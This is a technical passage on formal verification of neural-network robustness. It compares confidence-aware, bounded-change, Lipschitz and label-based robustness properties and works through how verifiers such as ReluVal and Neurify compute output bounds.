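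To check pairs with a verifier built for single inputs, Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network whose input is the pair. They then have to deal with softmax, whose exponentials their verifier, Marabou, does not support. The key is the lead d, the highest score minus the second highest. In a network with K classes, the confidence of the top class satisfies

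1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵈ) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The upper bound includes only the runner-up, while the lower bound is calculated as if all the other classes scored as highly as the runner-up. Both bounds follow an S-shaped curve, which is replaced with 35 straight segments.

The bounds coincide for two classes but can differ by 0.17 for three, and the general formula gives a difference of 0.5 for ten. The analysis has to lower its confidence threshold by this difference to remain sound, so a ten-class proof for confidence above 90% would require running the analysis with a threshold of about 40%. This is below the 50% that Athavale and colleagues' soundness theorem requires, so they limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

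They tested it on four networks with at most 50 neurons each, trained on tabular data about credit, income, criminal reoffending and law students. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved the property above 75%, even for large tolerances. For the other three, they proved it at thresholds above 50%, in 50 seconds or less. The income and law networks have only two classes, so the winning class always has a confidence of at least 50%, and a threshold just above that excludes only near-ties. A network can pass such a strict test if changes in its continuous features rarely alter its label, or if its scores are nearly tied across a wide band around each boundary. These proofs may therefore be better evidence that the networks' answers vary little than that the networks resist disturbances well.

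The method can also check fairness by comparing people who are nearly alike except for a sensitive attribute. Using ethnicity as that attribute in the reoffending network, Athavale and colleagues proved that predictions agree when confidence exceeds 99.9%. The proof took almost three hours. They also found a counterexample with a confidence of 96.9%. It remains unknown whether predictions always agree when confidence is between those two figures.

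A network can pass any such test by never being confident, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing all three greenhouse scores by 10 leaves every label the same but lowers confidence at 20 °C from 96% to 43%. A confidence threshold is informative only if confidence tracks how often the network is right.

### Robustness that takes confidence into account

Ordinary unchanged-label robustness treats all counterexamples alike, however low the network's confidence in the new label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, report that several kinds of model consistently give confident wrong answers to adversarial examples. But some counterexamples have low confidence. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, show a picture of a horse that is classified correctly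 with 86% confidence but, after a small change, is labeled a "deer" with only 24%. This violates ordinary robustness. They also show a picture of a ship that keeps its label after a small change, which doesn't violate the property even though the confidence falls from 96% to 22%.

Afzal and colleagues define variants for both cases. Under relaxed robustness, every x in the ball must either keep the label c or receive its new label with confidence below a threshold τ. The horse can pass if τ is 80%. Relaxed robustness makes sense if a person or another system checks low-confidence answers. But if a machine acts directly on the label, a wrong answer at 24% confidence does as much harm as one at 99%.

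If the confidence at x₀ is at least τ₁, strong robustness requires every x in the ball to keep the label c with confidence above a lower threshold τ₂. The ship example does not meet this requirement if τ₂ is 30%.

Top-k robustness, which comes from earlier work by Leino and Fredrikson, requires the same k classes to have the k highest scores throughout the ball, in any order. Top-1 robustness is the ordinary requirement that the label stay the same. If an image of a 7 has 9 as its runner-up, top-2 robustness allows an altered version to be labelled 9 with 7 in second place. But top-2 robustness fails if a new class takes second place, even when the label never changes, so it is not simply weaker than top-1 robustness. A looser version accepts an altered input if the top k classes match for at least one k up to a chosen limit. Another version allows confusion only within groups that the user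 names, such as 0 and 8.

To express confidence in a form that verifiers accept, Afzal and colleagues replace it with a condition on the lead, using the same two bounds as Athavale and colleagues. Because the user fixes the threshold in advance, they need no approximation of the S-shaped curve. Take a threshold of 80% and ten classes. The upper bound is below 0.8 when e⁻ᵈ is greater than ¼, or

d < ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

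The lower bound is above 0.8 when 9e⁻ᵈ is less than ¼, or

d > ln 36 ≈ 3.584.

A lead below 1.386 therefore guarantees a confidence under 80%, and a lead above 3.584 guarantees more than 80%. Between these values, the confidence depends on the scores of the other eight classes.

For relaxed robustness, the verifier allows a changed label only if the lead is below 1.386. Any proof is then valid for the true 80% threshold, but some counterexamples will be false alarms. With a lead of 1.386 and all nine other classes tied, the confidence is only 1/(1 + 9/4), or about 31%. For strong robustness, the false alarms are instead inputs that do have enough confidence. To guarantee more than 30% confidence with ten classes, the lead must exceed about 1.35, and an input that just misses this could have a confidence as high as 79%. Users of these counterexamples should therefore compute the actual confidences,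 which takes one network evaluation each.

The resulting conditions combine many comparisons with "and" and "or". For relaxed robustness, either c must beat every other class, or each class must have some other class scoring less than 1.386 below it. Many leading verifiers work best with much simpler conditions, so Afzal and colleagues build the logic into the network as extra layers. For the greenhouse classifier, the label "mild" corresponds to the two conditions 16 − t ≤ 0 and t − 24 ≤ 0, apart from ties. A new final output,

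y(t) = ReLU(16 − t) + ReLU(t − 24),

is zero when both conditions hold and positive when either fails. The question about labels has become an upper limit of zero on one output.

Conditions that mix "and" with "or" need an extra step, because a ReLU sum of zero means true for an "and", while a positive sum means true for an "or". To feed one into the other, Afzal and colleagues subtract the sum from a small constant, which reverses its meaning. The reversal is inexact near zero because ReLU networks are continuous. They choose the constants so that this error can produce a false alarm but never a false proof. With their settings, a false alarm misses the true condition by at most 0.0002, and they saw none caused by these layers in their experiments. The number of added neurons grows linearly with the length of the condition.

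Afzal and colleagues report results on 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The benchmarks come from 458 pairs of a network and a standard robustness property, reused with different variants and thresholds. On the digit networks, Marabou finished faster with the extra layers than with the same conditions written directly as constraints. The extra layers also made it possible to use α,β-CROWN, which was faster still.

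Raising the threshold for relaxed robustness generally produced more proofs and fewer counterexamples. It also reduced timeouts, since the verifier had less to rule out. The top-k variants were harder to verify. On the digit and small-photograph networks, α,β-CROWN proved ordinary robustness in 72% of cases and timed out in 13%. For the looser version of top-2 robustness, it proved 58% and timed out in 32%. Every case that satisfies ordinary robustness also satisfies this looser version, so the proof rate fell because the proofs were harder, not because the networks were less robust.

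Confidence differed greatly between sets of networks. In 45 cases involving German traffic signs, every reference image had a confidence of 100%. The verifier found counterexamples in 42 of them and timed out on the other three, whether the threshold was 60% or 98%. One small change switched the label from an 80 km/h speed limit to a 120 km/h limit with 99.99% confidence. All of these errors violate even relaxed robustness. On the digit networks, by contrast, every reference image had a confidence below 57%, and some correct answers had only about 23%. For networks like these, relaxed robustness with a threshold of 80% can allow almost any change of label, so proving it provides little assurance.

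## When one kind of property implies the other

Limits on a network's scores and an unchanged label generally do not imply each other. They become linked once we know how far apart the scores are. One extra layer is enough to translate either kind of property into the other.

### Two small counterexamples

Consider a classifier with one input x, between 0 and 10, and two scores:

f₁(x) = x + 1,  f₂(x) = x.

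Class 1's score, f₁, always exceeds class 2's score, f₂, by exactly 1, so the label never changes. However, f₁ ranges over [1, 11] and f₂ over [0, 10], which overlap almost entirely. The intervals alone do not rule out f₁ = 1 together with f₂ = 10, which would give class 2. The network never produces that pair, because the two values occur at opposite ends of the input region.

An unchanged label puts no limit on the scores. If we add the same function h(x) to every score, the margins stay the same, because h(x) cancels when we subtract one score from another. With h(x) = 1,000x, both scores would rise to about 10,000, and the score for class 1 would still be higher by 1 everywhere.

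Now let x lie between −1 and 1, with the scores

f₁(x) = 0.5 + 0.01x,  f₂(x) = 0.5 − 0.01x.

Both scores stay within [0.49, 0.51], but the label flips at x = 0. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0001 confines the scores to [0.4999, 0.5001], and the label still flips there. Overlapping intervals cannot guarantee an unchanged label, however narrow they are.

### Limits on scores that do fix the label

Suppose that we have proved lⱼ ≤ fⱼ(x) ≤ uⱼ for every class j and every x in the input region. If the lower bound of class c exceeds the upper bound of every other class, then for each j ≠ c

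f_c(x) ≥ l_c > uⱼ ≥ fⱼ(x),

so every input in the region receives the label c. The greenhouse classifier passes this test within 2 degrees of 19 °C. There the score for "cold" lies in [−5, −1] and the score for "hot" in [−7, −3], while the score for "mild" is always 0.

If l_c ≤ uⱼ for some other class j, the intervals alone cannot prove the label, because they allow f_c = l_c and fⱼ = uⱼ at the same input. The label may still hold, as it does when f_c = x + 1 and fⱼ = x. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use this worst case in training by penalising the network on an artificial score vector in which the correct class has its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. They found that networks trained this way adapt so that simple interval bounds, which are often very loose for ordinary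 networks, become tight.

Bounded-change robustness gives a similar guarantee. It requires every score to stay within δ of its value at the reference input x₀:

|fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x₀)| ≤ δ for every class j and every x within ε of x₀.

This is an output-interval property for each score, with bounds fⱼ(x₀) − δ and fⱼ(x₀) + δ. In the worst case, the score of class c falls by δ while a competitor's rises by δ, so each margin shrinks by at most 2δ:

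f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ f_c(x₀) − fⱼ(x₀) − 2δ.

If every margin of c at x₀ is greater than 2δ, every margin stays positive and the label cannot change.

Suppose the reference scores are (3.0, 1.0, 0.5), so class 1 leads the other classes by 2.0 and 2.5. If each score can change by at most δ = 0.9, these margins can shrink by at most 1.8, so the label cannot change. In the worst case, class 1 scores 2.1 and class 2 scores 1.9. With δ = 1.1, class 1 could fall to 1.9 while class 2 rises to 2.1, so the bound no longer guarantees the label. Class 3 still cannot win, because it can reach only 1.6. The label might stay the same even with δ = 1.1, since the scores for classes 1 and 2 may never reach these limits at the same input.

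If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, we can take δ = Lε without a separate proof, because no score can move by more than Lε. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, built networks with L = 1 for the L-infinity distance. Each unit outputs the largest coordinate-wise difference between its input and a stored vector, plus a constant. If no coordinate of the network's input moves by more than ε, no unit's output in any layer can either. The label therefore cannot change at any radius below half the lead of the top score, which is 1.0 for the scores above.

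The factor of 2 depends on how we measure changes in the outputs. If the whole score vector moves a Euclidean distance r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·r, because one score cannot rise by r while another falls by r. Brau and colleagues give the general rule. For a network with Lipschitz constant L in the p-norm (p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is L-infinity distance), the safe radius is

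lead / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The divisor is 2L for L-infinity distance and √2·L for Euclidean distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives a safe radius for general p-norms from the same margins. With L = 1, the example scores give safe radii of 1.0 in L-infinity distance and about 1.41 in Euclidean distance. These radii describe balls of different shapes, so the larger number does not mean a stronger guarantee.

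### Turning labels into intervals

Some classifiers have a single output and assign the positive class when that output is above 0. For these, keeping a positive label unchanged is an output-interval property. The output must lie in the interval from 0 upward, excluding 0 if a tie counts as a failure. To keep a negative label unchanged, the output must lie in the interval below 0.

Subtracting one score from the other reduces any two-score classifier to this case. For the scores x + 1 and x, the difference is always 1. For 0.5 + 0.01x and 0.5 − 0.01x, it is 0.02x, which ranges over [−0.02, 0.02]. The label is stable if the interval of differences excludes 0, whatever its width, so only the second classifier's label can change.

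With K classes, we add a final linear layer that computes the K − 1 margins of class c. For three classes with c = 1, the layer computes

g₁(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x),  g₂(x) = f₁(x) − f₃(x).

The added layer has weights (1, −1, 0) for g₁ and (1, 0, −1) for g₂, with no added constants. It turns the scores (3.0, 1.0, 0.5) into the margins (2.0, 2.5). The label stays at class 1 exactly when g₁ and g₂ both remain above 0 throughout the input region. Unchanged-label robustness of the original network thus becomes K − 1 one-sided interval properties of the extended network. This translation is exact, unlike the test with separate score intervals, because each margin compares two scores at the same input.

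Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, apply the same construction to any linear condition on the outputs. They also combine several conditions into one output. The label is safe when the smallest margin is positive, and ReLUs can compute a minimum, since

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The lowest value of this single output over the region shows the margin by which the property holds. The layers that Afzal and colleagues later used for labels discard this margin, because they output zero whenever the property holds. Bunel and colleagues point out that the conversion does not make verification easier. It does allow one procedure to handle many kinds of property.

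The margin layer does not depend on ReLUs either. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that multiply intermediate values together instead of applying activation functions. The paper also verifies robustness by minimizing one margin for each competing class.

The translation also works in the other direction. To express l ≤ f(x) ≤ u as a property of labels, we can build a classifier with the scores

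low(x) = l − f(x),  within(x) = 0,  high(x) = f(x) − u.

A classifier can label x "within" when f(x) lies strictly between l and u. The greenhouse classifier has this form, with the temperature in place of f(x) and bounds of 16 and 24 °C. The interval property and unchanged-label robustness then differ only at ties. The interval property accepts an output equal to u, while the strict rule for labels counts it as a failure.

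### Three choices within the contrast

One layer can convert either kind of property into the other, so the two differ little mathematically. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues draw a contrast that combines three separate choices: the shape of the input region, what the property constrains, and where its target comes from.

The properties for images combine a ball, a constraint on the label and a target taken from the network's own output. Those for the aircraft combine a box, a constraint on the steering angle and a limit chosen in advance. The table shows the four combinations of constraint and target, and each can apply to a ball, a box or a region of another shape.

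| The property constrains | Target fixed in advance | Target taken from the network at x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an output | The steering angle is at most 20 | Each output stays within δ of its value at x₀ |
| The label | Every input in the region gets the label "mild" | Every input keeps the label of x₀ |

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that steers a simulated drone, modelled on a gliding seed, by shifting its centre of mass. One property requires the network's output to be at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down, whenever the drone is above its target path by at least some distance. Because the path slopes, whether the drone is above it depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together. The input region for this property is therefore neither a box, which would give each position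 a separate range, nor a ball.

The choice of target most affects how useful a proof is. A target fixed in advance can rule out wrong answers, but someone has to know the right answer for the whole region. Using the network's own output at a reference input as the target removes that need, so a program can write properties for thousands of reference inputs automatically. But if the network is wrong at a reference input, the property can still hold when nearby inputs get the same or a similar wrong answer. For example, a heater network that requests 12 kW at some temperature can have perfect bounded-change robustness there while overloading its 9 kW cable.

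### Four definitions of robustness

Papers often use the single word "robustness" for properties that make these choices differently. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separated four of them and linked each to a method of training. Every definition concerns all inputs x within ε of a reference input x₀ whose label in the data set is y:

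- Classification robustness requires class y to have the highest score at x. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, aims at this property.
- Standard robustness requires ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ. This is bounded-change robustness, and Casadio and colleagues associate it with adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst nearby inputs that a search can find.
- Lipschitz robustness requires ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖, so the permitted change shrinks to nothing as x approaches x₀.
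- Strong classification robustness requires the output for class y to exceed a threshold η at x. It serves as a substitute for classification robustness in training, because the step that picks the highest score gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

Classification robustness in this sense differs from unchanged-label robustness because it requires the label given in the data set, so a network that mislabels x₀ automatically fails it. Casadio and colleagues themselves criticise training that compares outputs with the data set's labels, because it mixes accuracy with robustness. They prefer to compare outputs with the network's own output at x₀.

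Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies bounded-change robustness with δ = εL, because ‖x − x₀‖ is at most ε. The converse is false. The greenhouse heater that drops from 9 kW to 0 within 0.01 °C satisfies bounded-change robustness at 20 °C with δ = 9, for any radius that stays within the working range, but it violates Lipschitz robustness for every L below 900. Every ReLU network satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some sufficiently large L, so the property is restrictive only when someone fixes L in advance.

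Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is at least 0.5. If class y has more than half the total, no other class can match it. With η = 0.4, the outputs (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) satisfy the strong version for class 1, even though class 2 has the highest probability.

Neither bounded-change nor Lipschitz robustness implies either of the classification properties, or the reverse. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined images of the digit 7. The network gives the clear image an 85% probability of being a 7 and the ambiguous one only 51%, with 9 as the alternative. Suppose that δ is 5 percentage points:

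| Probability of 7 before and after a small change | Bounded change | Unchanged label |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | holds | holds |
| 85% to 45% | fails | fails |
| 51% to 91% | fails | holds |
| 51% to 49% | holds | fails |

By the 2δ rule, the label cannot change if the top class leads by more than 2δ. If 7 scores 85%, the other classes share 15%, so 7 leads by at least 70 points and any δ below 35 points keeps the label unchanged. If 7 scores 51% and 9 scores the remaining 49%, the lead is 2 points and δ must be below 1 point. In general, neither kind of property implies the other, but for a particular reference input, a small enough δ always keeps the label unchanged unless the top scores are tied.

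Casadio and colleagues argue that bounded change is the better criterion for the ambiguous image. In their view, a slight disturbance should not raise confidence from 51% to 91%, but a drop from 51% to 49% is harmless. This view is reasonable if people or other programs use the probabilities. But if a sorting machine uses only the label, the jump to 91% has no effect, while the drop to 49% sends the item to the wrong place.

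### Training for one definition and testing another

Casadio and colleagues then trained small classifiers for different definitions of robustness and tested each classifier on the other definitions. They used two ten-class image sets, one of clothing and one of German traffic signs. For each set, they trained one network normally and the others with an added penalty for violating strong classification, bounded-change or Lipschitz robustness near the training images. The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52.

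They ran the proofs with the verifier Marabou on networks with 30 hidden neurons. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which classification and bounded-change robustness held. The figure before the slash is for clothing, and the one after it is for traffic signs.

| Property tested | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for bounded change | Trained for Lipschitz |
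|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Bounded change | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image, not even those trained for it. Yet training for Lipschitz robustness gave better results on bounded change than training for bounded change itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property to verify a weaker one. However, the chosen numbers inflate the difference. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allows a change of at most 1 even at the edge of the ball, while the bounded-change test allows 10. The Lipschitz penalty therefore pushed towards a limit at least ten times tighter than the test required. Training for bounded change with δ = 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

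The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied bounded change on every image but kept the correct label on only 34%. A δ of 10 guarantees the label only when the top score leads by more than 20, and few of the images can have had such a lead.

Training for strong classification robustness barely helped with anything, including ordinary classification robustness, which it is supposed to imply. This is possibly because the implication requires outputs to be probabilities. These networks instead produced scores between −100 and 100, because Marabou could not handle softmax. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to those scores, a class could exceed it and still score lower than another.

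Casadio and colleagues also attacked versions of the networks with 100 hidden neurons, using gradient search to look for violations of each property. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness always resisted attacks on bounded-change and Lipschitz robustness better than networks trained for bounded change. Neither training for strong classification nor training for bounded change gave much protection against attacks on the other property. Adversarial training gave the best defence against attacks on these two properties, but it lowered accuracy on traffic signs from 92.4% to 83.5%. Random sampling was almost useless as a test because at least 98% of sampled inputs satisfied the bounded-change and strong classification properties.

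Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible, mainly because these properties become inconsistent when the balls around training images cross a true boundary between classes. Bounded-change and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem because they allow the outputs to change gradually across a boundary, so they can hold everywhere without forcing the network to give every input the same label. But δ and L are harder to choose than a label. Casadio and colleagues concede that L is the least interpretable parameter, since it relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs. Limiting the change in outputs also does not replace checking the label when later decisions depend on it.

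The networks' failure to satisfy Lipschitz robustness on any image is due more to the training method and the strict limit than to the property itself. A penalty encourages a low Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee one. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose construction guarantees one. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, and ReLU has a constant of 1. For Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the whole network satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 1 at every input, and no verifier is needed. This alone does not make the labels robust, because if training ignores the margins, the safe radii can be correct but close to zero.

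A controller has no labels, so the useful comparison is between limits on how much its output changes and fixed bounds on that output. Kessler and colleagues trained their drone network with a penalty based on Lipschitz robustness and tested it against both kinds of property. The distance above the path beyond which they could prove that the network would pitch the drone down fell from 46 with ordinary training to 30 with the penalty, but the corresponding distance below the path stayed at 42. They consider such wide tolerances useless in practice. Making an output less sensitive does not move it into the right interval, and neither network satisfied a property that required outputs between 0.184 and 0.19 near the path.

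Kessler and colleagues could not state Lipschitz robustness directly for their verifier, so they tested bounded change with δ = L/ε. Lipschitz robustness implies bounded change with δ = εL, which is a million times smaller than L/ε when ε = 0.001. Passing their test is therefore very weak evidence of Lipschitz robustness, although failing it rules Lipschitz robustness out. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the ordinary network passed at 17.0% of the training points and the specially trained one at 23.9%.

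### Sorting a steering angle into bins

A designer can turn any quantity into a label by dividing its range into bins. This allows the use of methods for classifiers, but it discards the distances between values, which matter to a controller. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) studied networks that steer a car from camera images. Some networks predicted an angle and others only a direction. They labelled angles below −3.75° "left", angles above 3.75° "right" and everything between "straight". The angles in their data ran from about −51° to 47.5°.

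With these bins, the label can stay the same despite a large error. A change from −4° to −50° turns a slight bend into a very sharp one, but both angles count as "left". Conversely, a change from 3.7° to 3.8° would make little difference to the car, but it changes the label from "straight" to "right" and violates unchanged-label robustness.

The attacks that Chernikova and colleagues ran show the same mismatch. With tiny changes to the images, they made one of the direction networks output whichever direction they chose, every time. The direction networks never compute an angle, so this result does not show how many degrees of steering error an attacker could cause. In one example from their attack on an angle network, the output moved by only 2°, from −4.25° to −2.25°, but sorting those angles into the bins would change the label from "left" to "straight".

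Narrower bins reduce the steering error that can occur without changing the label, but they create more boundaries. With bins 1° wide, two angles in the same bin differ by less than 1°, while two angles in neighbouring bins may be almost equal or nearly 2° apart. Suppose that small changes to an image can move a network's angle by up to 0.1° in either direction. The label can then change whenever the original angle lies within 0.1° of a boundary, which is true of about a fifth of all angles. Bounded-change robustness with δ = 0.1° holds for every angle and limits the steering error directly.

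## How verifiers compute output ranges and check both kinds of property

The steering network from the ReluVal paper is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how verifiers bound a network's outputs and tighten bounds that are too loose.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an interval, using these rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

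[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

Multiplying by a positive weight scales both ends of an interval, and a negative weight also swaps them. Each rule covers every combination of values in the intervals, so the final interval always contains the true output range. ReluVal rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up to keep this true despite floating-point error.

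The steering network's two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output, which must be at most 20, is the first minus the second after a ReLU on each. For x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], both units are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing:

2x + 3y: [8, 12] + [3, 15] = [11, 27]

x + y: [4, 6] + [1, 5] = [5, 11]

output: [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]

The result extends past 20, so it does not prove the property. But the output can't actually reach 22, because that would require the first unit to be 27, which happens only at (6, 5), and the second to be 5, which happens only at (4, 1). The calculation treats the two units as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same x and y. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem. The interval for each unit is exact, but the interval for their difference is more than twice as wide as the true range, [6, 16]. In a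 deeper network, the excess from one layer feeds into the next and can grow quickly.

ReluVal reduces the excess by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. For each neuron it keeps a lower and an upper bound, both linear formulas in the network's inputs. In the steering network the two bounds coincide, and the subtraction becomes

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y.

ReluVal inserts the intervals for x and y only at this point. The result is [6, 16], which proves the property. Wang and colleagues report that these symbolic intervals reduced the error in output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic.

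### Splitting the input region

As mentioned earlier, plain interval arithmetic can also prove the limit of 20 after a cut at y = 3. The intervals for the hidden units show why:

| Angle y | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| 3 to 5 | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

Together the two halves give [2, 20]. Cutting x at 5 instead would give [1, 21], which is still too wide. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by multiplying the width of each input's interval by a bound on how strongly that input affects the output. Here x scores 2 × 1 = 2 and y scores 4 × 2 = 8, so it cuts y. Wang and colleagues found that this rule reduced average running time by 96%.

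ReluVal repeats the process on any piece that remains unsettled. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece, in case that input is a counterexample. If the output always rises or always falls with one input, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's interval. The steering angle rises with both x and y, so its minimum is at (4, 1) and its maximum is at (6, 5).

Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting brings the computed range as close to the true one as desired. If we cut every input's interval into N equal pieces and combine the results from all the resulting boxes, then

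excess width ≤ 2L · w(X) / N,

where w(X) is the width of the widest input interval. L is a constant for which the computed output interval is never more than L times as wide as the widest input interval. For the steering network, w(X) is 4 and L is 7, so the bound is 56/N. The actual excess is 12/N, with 6/N at each end. With N = 10, the computed range is [5.4, 16.6].

L describes the interval calculation and can be much larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant, which is only 3 for the steering network if we measure input changes in L-infinity distance. A network whose outputs change slowly may therefore still need many splits.

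The number of pieces needed depends on how close the limit is to the true maximum. To prove a limit of 16.1 by plain interval arithmetic with equal splits, we need N = 60, or 3,600 boxes. We can't prove a limit of exactly 16 this way, however many equal splits we use, although the symbolic formula proves it at once.

The larger obstacle is the number of inputs. Cutting each of d inputs into N pieces produces Nᵈ boxes. With five inputs and N = 10, that is 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes even if each pixel's interval were cut only once. Choosing the cuts well helps, but splitting inputs is mainly useful for networks with few inputs.

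### ReLUs that may be on or off

Symbolic intervals are exact as long as each ReLU is either on for the whole input region, so its output equals its input, or off for the whole region, so its output is zero. But if a ReLU is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, no single linear formula describes its output.

If we widen the steering network's input region to [1, 9] × [−1, 7], the first unit, 2x + 3y, ranges over [−1, 39]. Because it can be negative, though only in a tiny corner of the region, ReluVal discards its formula and replaces the ReLU's output with the constant interval [0, 39]. The second unit, x + y, ranges over [0, 16] and keeps its formula, but its terms can no longer cancel with those of the first. ReluVal therefore computes an output range of [−16, 39], the same as plain interval arithmetic gives, while the true range is [−0.5, 23].

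Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced ReluVal's successor, Neurify, which keeps a formula in these cases too. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

This is a linear relaxation. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a band around it, and neither edge of the band is ever more than −lu/(u − l) from the true output. In the widened region, l = −1 and u = 39, so the slope is 39/40 = 0.975 and the error is at most 0.975. Subtracting x + y from both lines gives

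0.95x + 1.925y ≤ output ≤ 0.95x + 1.925y + 0.975.

The computed range is now [−0.975, 23]. Its upper end is exact, and its lower end is off by less than half a unit. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report that the relaxation removed 59.64% more of the overestimation error on average than symbolic intervals did.

The relaxation also helps find counterexamples. Its upper formula is largest at (9, 7), which is the counterexample given earlier for this region. The upper bound of 23 alone does not refute the limit of 20, because a bound can exceed the true maximum.

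### Bounding margins instead of scores

All of these calculations apply directly to an output-interval property, which needs only a lower or upper bound on a given output. Checking that a label is unchanged takes a further step, because separate score intervals do not show which scores occur together. Suppose the steering network's two hidden units, after their ReLUs, are the scores of a two-class classifier. Over the original region, the exact score intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11]. Both contain 11, so the intervals alone do not rule out a tie, even though the first score exceeds the second by x + 2y, which is always at least 6.

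Verifiers therefore bound the margin directly, usually by adding the margin layer described earlier. This layer helps only if the verifier carries formulas through it, not just intervals. Plain interval arithmetic would compute [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which includes 0 and so doesn't rule out a tie.

If the scores come from a linear layer, a verifier can merge that layer with the margin layer before inserting intervals. For the earlier scores x + 1 and x, with x between 0 and 10, subtracting the separate intervals gives [−9, 11]. Merging the layers first cancels x and gives a margin of exactly 1. Merging can make plain interval arithmetic much more effective for checking labels, though it cannot recover dependencies lost in earlier layers.

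Neurify builds the subtraction into a constraint. For the required class t and another class o, it takes the lower formula for the score of t and the upper formula for the score of o, then asks a linear solver whether any input in the region satisfies

lower formula for t − upper formula for o < 0.

If the formulas allow no input on which o beats t, then o can never beat t. If the solver finds such an input, Neurify runs the network on it, because the formulas are only bounds and o may not actually beat t there. A classifier with ten classes needs nine of these comparisons, while an interval on a single output needs one or two bounds.

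ReluVal's results on handwritten digits show how quickly verification gets harder as the radius grows. Wang and colleagues tested a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and an accuracy of 98.28%. They proved that 956 of 1,000 test images keep their label within an L-infinity radius of 1, but could prove this for only 721 within a radius of 2. The unit must be one grey level, since a radius of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale would include every possible image.

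They also report proofs for 39.4% of 5,000 images at radii up to 5. The 5,000 probably counts the same 1,000 images once at each of five radii. If so, radii 3, 4 and 5 together contributed only about 293 of the 1,970 proofs. Timeouts also increased with the radius, so the fall in proofs does not measure how many images were vulnerable.

### What plain interval arithmetic can and cannot prove

Plain interval arithmetic is fast enough to run at every step of training, and Gowal and colleagues used it to train networks whose interval bounds are tight. Suitable training might therefore make more elaborate methods unnecessary.

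Consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where 0 belongs to the class "inner" and the other two to "outer". Balls of any radius α below 1 around these points do not touch, so a classifier can be robust at all three. One family of networks that achieves this is

g(x) = ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(−x − s) − (1 − s),

where s is a fixed number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The label is "outer" when g is positive and "inner" when it is negative. Every network in the family labels all three balls correctly for every α below 1.

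Interval arithmetic cannot always show this. For the middle ball with α above s, each ReLU has the interval [0, α − s]. Their sum therefore has an upper bound of 2(α − s), although the two ReLUs are never on at the same time. The bound on g is negative only when

α < (1 + s)/2.

The proof works for radii below 0.5 when s = 0 and below 0.95 when s = 0.9. For any chosen radius below 1, we can make the proof work by raising s, but no single s works for all such radii.

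Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this kind of failure is unavoidable. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius.

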